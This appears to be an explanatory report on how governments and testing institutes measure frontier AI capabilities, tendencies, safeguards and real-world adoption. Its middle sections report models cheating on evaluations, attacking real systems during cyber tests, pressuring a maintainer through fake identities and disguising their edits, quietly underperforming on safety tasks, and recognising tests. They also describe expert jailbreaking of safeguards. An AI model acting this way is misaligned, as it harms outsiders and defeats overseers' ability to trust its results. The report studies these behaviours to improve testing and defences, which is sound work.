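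The curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

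METR's best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this easy stretch can't explain their growth since then. It could matter more for UK AISI's cyber series, because 16 minutes is in the middle of that range. But Fithian's result is for METR's tasks, and cyber tasks may not follow the same pattern.

Statistical details matter more as a test becomes too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

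### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the tasks it could have contained, so part of any score is luck. If a model solves half of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 50%, plus or minus about 10 points. To halve that margin, testers would need 400 tasks.

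Running the same 100 tasks ten times measures more precisely how a model does on those tasks, but doesn't show whether another 100 would have been harder. Adding 900 new tasks would help show that, though tasks that resemble each other give less information than independent ones. UK AISI therefore draws 1,000 new samples from its tasks and attempts, recalculates the time horizon for each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

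Testing two models on the same tasks makes a change in capability easier to detect. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 58. If each were tested on a different set of 100 tasks, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points and could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same tasks, and the new model solved 10 that the old one failed and failed 2 that the old one solved, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, so the improvement would probably be real. The margin shrinks because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and only the tasks on which the models differ affect the comparison.

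When METR moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by UK AISI, it compared models' results on the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, but the 95% intervals overlapped so much that the change looked like noise. When METR compared the scores task by task, however, it found that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, had done significantly better with the old software.

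### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The results below, from UK AISI's December 2025 trends report, cover models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, so they track the frontier and don't rank companies.

| Subject | Test | Early result | Latest result in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
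| Software | Tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Biology knowledge | More than 280 open-ended questions | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | Up to 60% above it |
| Laboratory problems | Questions about experiments that have gone wrong | First model to beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models in summer 2025 |

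The comparisons with experts sound more dramatic than they are. People with a PhD or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions, which UK AISI deliberately made difficult. The best model's score was 60% higher, or about 61%, so it still missed almost 40% of the marks.

A better guide to misuse is whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is only one step towards making a virus.

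Models were weaker at linking steps. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they struggled to put the pieces in the right order. In the self-replication tests, the best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power but much worse at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. A government that looked only at the average score would not have seen which steps were difficult.

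In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, which usually requires at least ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half of attempts rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. UK AISI gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace could be faster.

### UK AISI's cyber series in 2026

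UK AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, but the two estimates cover different periods. The chart in the Trends Report starts in 2023, while the newer estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. The faster pace may therefore have begun a year or more before the institute detected it.

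The estimate depends on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period. This supports the estimate well because METR uses different tasks, but both estimates use the same method and could share its errors.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were above both trends. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks every time within the usual budget, and without the limit it also passed the sixth every time. The institute couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and the list of posts on UK AISI's blog shows no newer cyber time horizon up to late October.

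In spring 2026, cyber ranges were still hard enough to separate new models from earlier ones. Mythos Preview finished an attack on a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished it. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are wide (about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5), so these results don't show that Mythos Preview was better.

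In November, METR published newer figures for software work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimates that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year.

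UK AISI also measures how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models. It finds the earlier closed model that each open model matches and counts the months between their releases. This measure doesn't use human completion times, so errors in those times can't distort it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from UK AISI, reports that by July 2026 open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the shorter tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. UK AISI gives the range result less weight because it has only a few ranges.

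The lag could widen again, since this evidence does not show how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview's jump. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber capabilities.

### Tests that become too easy

When the best model passes every task in a test, the test gives only a lower limit on that model's ability. A wide uncertainty range is an early sign that a test is close to this point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by Understanding AI.

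The range is so wide because METR has few long tasks. When METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. UK AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Even a perfect score on six tasks leaves a lot of doubt about a model's true success rate, because a model that solves 61% of such tasks would pass all six about one time in 20.

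Adding longer tasks helps only briefly, because models soon solve most of those too. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. A testing body should therefore start on the next set while the best models still fail a good share of the current one. Waiting for perfect scores leaves a gap in the series just when progress may be fastest.

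Testers can also keep an old task set useful by requiring a higher success rate or allowing a smaller token budget. UK AISI does both, with an 80% threshold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. These limits let testers distinguish between strong models, but the results are less informative about what a determined attacker could do.

### Leaked answers, cheating and NIST's withheld data

If a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, the model's score can rise without any gain in skill. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same type and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions. A gap that widens with each generation of models suggests a leak. UK AISI tries to prevent leaks by keeping its chemistry and biology questions private.

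NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on withheld data. It opened with three tests and results from one model, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). Organisations can supply an unpublished dataset with a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST scores every model on the same data and plans a public leaderboard showing each model's score and its uncertainty.

All three tests require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. If the genome trials were independent, an error rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, compared with about ten points for 100 tasks.

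None of these tests covers hacking or weapons, so AITE can't replace the work of CAISI or UK AISI. It could help a fire service or a hospital choose a model, and produce a long series of comparable results if NIST keeps the data secret and the tests unchanged. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests and to hold sensitive but unclassified data. It has given no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

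Withheld data is harder to protect when a model runs on its developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. Such an arrangement could hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. It would suit NIST well, because few companies will hand over the weights of their best models.

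Models can also find answers during a test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model exploited flaws in the test software to learn about hidden checks, and in another task extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

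Counting a cheating attempt as a success overstates the model's skill at the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Testers should publish the result both ways, fix the flaw that allowed the cheating, and run the task again. If they run only the newest model on the fixed task, they can't compare it fairly with older ones.

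### Elicitation and changed budgets

A model may score low because the testers didn't elicit its full capabilities. UK AISI spent two weeks improving its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, on one set of cyber tasks. When it ran the same model on a separate set, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the model needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. If UK AISI had measured the gain on the original tasks, the improvement might only have shown that the scaffold was tuned to them.

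In a long series, a change of this size could look like progress in the model. A government needs two results for each model. One should come from a fixed setup, to show the trend, and the other from the strongest setup the testers can build, to show what the model can do now. If the government can get only one, the choice should depend on the decision it has to make. A ministry deciding whether hospitals need urgent protection needs the result from the strongest setup, even if nobody can compare it with last year's.

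The computing budget has become just as important. The AI Security Institute (AISI) observes that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results because models soon lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the frontier's 80% cyber time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

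A fixed token budget affects the trend as well as the individual scores. For models released over the previous year, the trend line was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The smaller budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models have the most to gain on those tasks. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours.

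Extra computing power doesn't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. Testers should therefore vary the budget by subject and find out where the score stops rising.

The best way to report results is a curve that shows success at several budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower limit. UK AISI now tests at several budgets, but this multiplies the cost, and it is still looking for ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. It has also released optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more money for tests with uncertain estimates.

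A low token cap can mislead because criminals can afford to exceed it. A run of 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap of 2.5 million, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Clean test networks and defended systems

UK AISI's published range results come from simulated networks that are easier to attack than a well-protected company. In the ranges it described in July 2026, the model started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A success there shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weak network, but not how often it would succeed against a bank whose security team is watching.

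UK AISI plans to add active defences. It would learn most by running the same models on the same range with the defences on and off, since the difference would show how much protection they give. Officials could use this to decide which defences to recommend to hospitals, for example. If models succeeded as often with the defences on as with them off, that would be a much more serious warning than another high score on an undefended network.

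Software tests have a similar weakness, because tasks that a computer can mark are tidier than most work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found in their own research work. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam used METR-style horizons extrapolated from another index, and the companies' tasks were different. But together with Epoch's result, they are a good reason not to assume that an AI system with a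 one-week time horizon can replace an employee for a week.

### Changing the tasks without breaking the series

A testing body has to replace tasks that have become too easy, have leaked or turn out to contain errors. When it does, it should test the same models on both the old and new sets for a while, and keep many of the same tasks in both. Otherwise, the first results on the new set can't be compared with earlier ones.

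In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

Multiplying the older series by a fixed number, as statisticians sometimes do to join two series, wouldn't have worked here because the old models' horizons fell and the new ones' rose. A reader who took the older models from the old set and the newer ones from the new set would also get the wrong trend, unless METR had marked where one set ended and the other began. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current results, labels the two versions separately.

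METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A government can reduce this problem by writing down the mix it wants before it looks for tasks. For example, it might decide that a fifth of the set should take an expert more than eight hours and that a quarter should involve web applications. New tasks can then replace old ones of the same type.

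UK AISI used a simpler method to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It had 96 cyber tasks by July 2026 but based the comparison on 70 of them so it could include earlier results. It also ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed model as in the 70-task comparison. The choice of tasks or token budget is therefore less likely to have produced the result.

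Companies sometimes withdraw old models, which was one reason METR could not retest all of them. A testing body could ask for continued access to retired models when it negotiates agreements with companies. It should also include a few open-weight models in every round, because nobody can withdraw or alter its saved copies. If a saved model's score rises by more than chance can explain, the test has changed, and the testers can look for the cause before they report that frontier models have improved.

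## Measuring how models behave and how well safeguards hold

A model's capability is what it can do when testers try to get its best performance. Its tendency is how often it does something in a given situation when it could have acted differently. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs, so it has the skill. But the testers had asked it to attack, so the runs don't show how often it would attack a network without being asked.

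A few successes can prove that a model has a capability, but a tendency is a rate that changes with the situation. After models attacked real people during one of UK AISI's tests in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each exercise had a permitted target, and the model started with a summary of its failed attempts to reach it. The testers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains free software.

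| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
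| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

The rates also depend heavily on the exercise. Anthropic built its own version, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of those runs, compared with 1% or less in UK AISI's exercises. A government that tracks a tendency over time therefore has to use the same situations each time, as it would use the same tasks in a capability test.

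### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 300 runs, that chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so a tester who sees no misbehaviour can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of runs, which statisticians call the rule of three.

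Opus 5.5 had a clean record in 300 runs, but these were 100 exercises run three times each, so they were not independent. If repeats of an exercise always ended the same way, the testers would have only 100 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3%. That limit also applies only to exercises like the ones they used.

A misbehavior rate of 1% could still matter a great deal. If companies gave a model 100,000 such tasks a day, it would misbehave 1,000 times daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 independent runs with no misbehavior, and each run can take a model well over 100 steps.

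Testers can learn more from a limited number of runs by also counting the steps that lead up to a harmful act, which are more common than the act itself. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded five stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering the code. Every model often investigated outsiders, but only Opus 5.5 never went on to develop and test an attack on one, which is better evidence of restraint than its final score alone.

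### Expert effort as a measure of safeguards

UK AISI measures safeguards by attacking them. Its experts pose as users seeking help the system is meant to refuse, and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. The institute uses expert time as its indicator because a pass-or-fail test would have given every system the same result.

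In its Trends Report, AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

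Two models are too few to show a trend, and the institute found that progress was uneven. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models. Safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other misuse, even in the same model. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the main factor is how much work a company puts into its defences. A government therefore can't assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable.

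Expert time has weaknesses as an indicator. One team may be luckier than another, and an attack that took days to find takes minutes to repeat once somebody publishes it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so if experts need fewer hours next year, the cause may be better tools rather than weaker safeguards. Testers should also record the computing cost, the number of requests, and whether the company's monitoring would have caught the attacker before the attack succeeded.

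A successful attack also doesn't prove that the model's answer was correct or that a novice could use it. Safeguards can change between the test and the release. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that, after UK AISI's testing, it launched the model with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access.

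Developers of open-weight models can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI assessed this approach for open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective and selective, but that further training might undo it.

Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model only delays misuse of a capability, because other developers eventually build models with the same capability. Open models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a government should probably plan on having only months to prepare.

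### The persuasion experiments

Testers have to study people to measure how persuasive a model is. UK AISI's largest published study of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It consisted of three experiments on political persuasion, with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

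Larger models were more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the average change in opinion. Two other methods had a bigger effect. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the best instructions, which told it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. With persuasion training, small open models could rival much larger ones, so a government can't track this risk by watching only the biggest developers.

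The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims it made fell from 78% to 62%. Over a third of the change in participants' opinions remained a month later.

The participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas an ordinary voter can end the conversation. The study covered only one country and measured stated opinions rather than votes. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what chatbots can do rather than what they do by default.

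In a separate UK AISI experiment that was closer to ordinary use, people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both methods increased belief in true information and reduced belief in false information, and their effects were almost the same size. AISI notes, however, that other studies have found chatbots increase belief in misinformation.

### Tests that reached real systems

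In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

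In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

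Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that is a poor estimate of how often it does so, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But the model took unauthorised actions even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

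Anthropic found four other incidents, all in tests the same outside partner had built. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
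- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models attacked real systems, so the problem is not limited to one developer or testing body.

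### Confusion or bad judgement

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. If the models sincerely believed this, the remedy would be to fix the test. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them finish the task, and that it should not have relied on their statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

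Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the UK incident:

1. They took the record of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as long-running agents normally do.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and no internet connection.
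4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence that confusion alone doesn't explain the behaviour. It also shows a problem with tests that ask a model what it would do or what is right, because Mythos 5 could have passed such a test and then attacked anyway. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 responded better to evidence, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A developer may therefore need different remedies for the two models.

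Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently, so the results can overstate or understate how harmful it would be in real life. It may attack more readily if its victims appear to be simulated, or behave better than usual if the testers appear to be checking its conduct.

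Both problems affected UK AISI's 100 exercises. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. This weakens the finding in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models in pre-release tests. It may have attacked partly because it treated the exercises as unreal, although the attacks still broke the limits of its task.

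Mythos 5 rarely (in 2% of runs) raised the possibility that the exercise was testing its conduct, although it identified this purpose 45% of the time when the testers asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models were much more suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors came from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

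Models can pick up clues that testers overlook. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

A model that recognises a test could also distort capability measurements by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. For its 2025 Trends Report, the institute searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Testers should therefore repeat the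 search for each new model.

Three remedies help to some extent. The first is to make tests more realistic, for instance by starting from a record of real work, as the replay experiment did. GPT-6 Astra still recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis.

Another approach is to use data from real work. OpenAI reported signs of a model believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, far below the rates for its models in UK AISI's exercises. At that rate, a model would still treat its surroundings as a simulation about 7,600 times in a million real tasks. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Real data also has limits, because serious misconduct is rare and the companies control the records.

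Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. UK AISI trained small programs, called probes, to recognise deliberate underperformance from this activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning got worse as tasks became harder. On a larger model using tools, both methods were less accurate. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak evidence that the model was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. Probes are a useful second check, but a government shouldn't approve a model just because a probe found nothing.

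### Running tests safely

After the incident, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff now have to justify access for each test. The institute is also building finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. It searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

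Testers should tell the model which systems it may attack. Neither UK AISI nor Anthropic's partner had done this clearly. But the three attacks after an explicit "DO NOT ATTACK" instruction show that instructions aren't enough. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. For example, a network could offer local copies of common software tools while blocking uploads, messages and new accounts.

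Monitoring should cover a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic found that new monitors that review the reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. UK AISI discovered its own incident through unusual network traffic, but only three days after the behaviour began.

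Cutting off internet access may have little effect on some capability tests. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest range without it, although a configuration error had given the model more access to the company's internal systems than the testers intended. Tests of a model's tendencies are affected more, because a simulated internet gives the model more chances to notice that something is wrong. Testers have to accept some loss of realism in these tests, because a model with real internet access could attack real people.

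These incidents don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. The models were told to hack something, often faced extremely hard tasks, and ran without the filters that most customers' versions have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday work, and found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But companies increasingly give agents long, difficult tasks with little supervision, which resembles the tests more closely than ordinary chat does. Testers could get closer to a rate for ordinary use by changing one condition at a time, first turning the filters back on, then replacing the hacking task with ordinary software work, and reporting the rate at each step.

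## Observing AI systems in everyday use

Even a realistic test before release can't show who will use a model, what they will use it for, or what will happen as a result. A model that gets 95% of medical questions right may do little harm in a clinic where doctors check every answer, but a lot of harm in an app that patients use alone. Customers also connect models to tools and data that the tests didn't cover. Governments have to collect information after release to learn how models are used and what effects they have.

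### Three types of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about AI systems in everyday use into three types, each usually held by different organisations.

| Information | Usual holder | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Model hosts, whose computers run the model | Volume of use by industry and region | Competitors could learn where the gaps in the market are |
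| Application usage | Developers of applications, such as a CV-screening service | What each request is for, and how often the AI uses tools such as a web browser | Users' conversations are private |
| Impacts and incidents | Affected people, regulators and journalists, with companies holding records of misuse | Accidents, unfair decisions, closed accounts | It is hard to show that AI was the cause |

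One company can develop a model, host it and run the application that uses it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, so it holds most of the usage data. When a language-learning app uses an OpenAI model, the app's developer knows what its learners are doing. OpenAI processes the same requests, but the developer may expect OpenAI not to look at them.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three types of data. Suppose complaints of racial bias in hiring rise. The complaints alone don't show whether AI is involved. Data from hosts could show how many recruiters use AI, and data from applications could show whether the AI rejects candidates before a person reads their CVs. With all three, a regulator could find out whether one popular model was causing the same unfairness at many employers.

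### Business surveys

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses. It surveys a different group of 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives the survey about once every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that each round brought in about 20,000 responses in late 2025. The current question asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks.

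Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also runs a voluntary survey of businesses every two weeks. It lists AI technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and counts a business as an AI user if it uses at least one. In June 2026, 38,637 businesses replied, a response rate of 26.7%. The survey leaves out finance, farming, energy supply, and public health and education, and AI could matter a great deal in several of these sectors.

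*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a second British survey, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that asks businesses about eight AI technologies. The share of businesses that reported using AI ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

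Researchers have also surveyed executives and workers and used payment data. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) charts the share of businesses that pay for an AI product, using data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments.

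| Who or what | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, late October 2026 |
| UK businesses with 10 or more staff (ONS) | Any listed AI technology | 35%, June 2026 |
| UK businesses (telephone survey) | Use of AI | 32%, January to April 2026 |
| EU businesses with 10 or more staff (Eurostat) | Any of eight AI technologies | 20%, 2025 |
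| Executives in four countries | Active use of AI by their firm | 69%, published in February 2026 |
| US workers | Generative AI used for their job | 43%, early 2026 |
| Businesses in payment records | Payment for an AI product | Over 50%, September 2026 |

### Why the estimates differ

The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", in order to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). When it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%.

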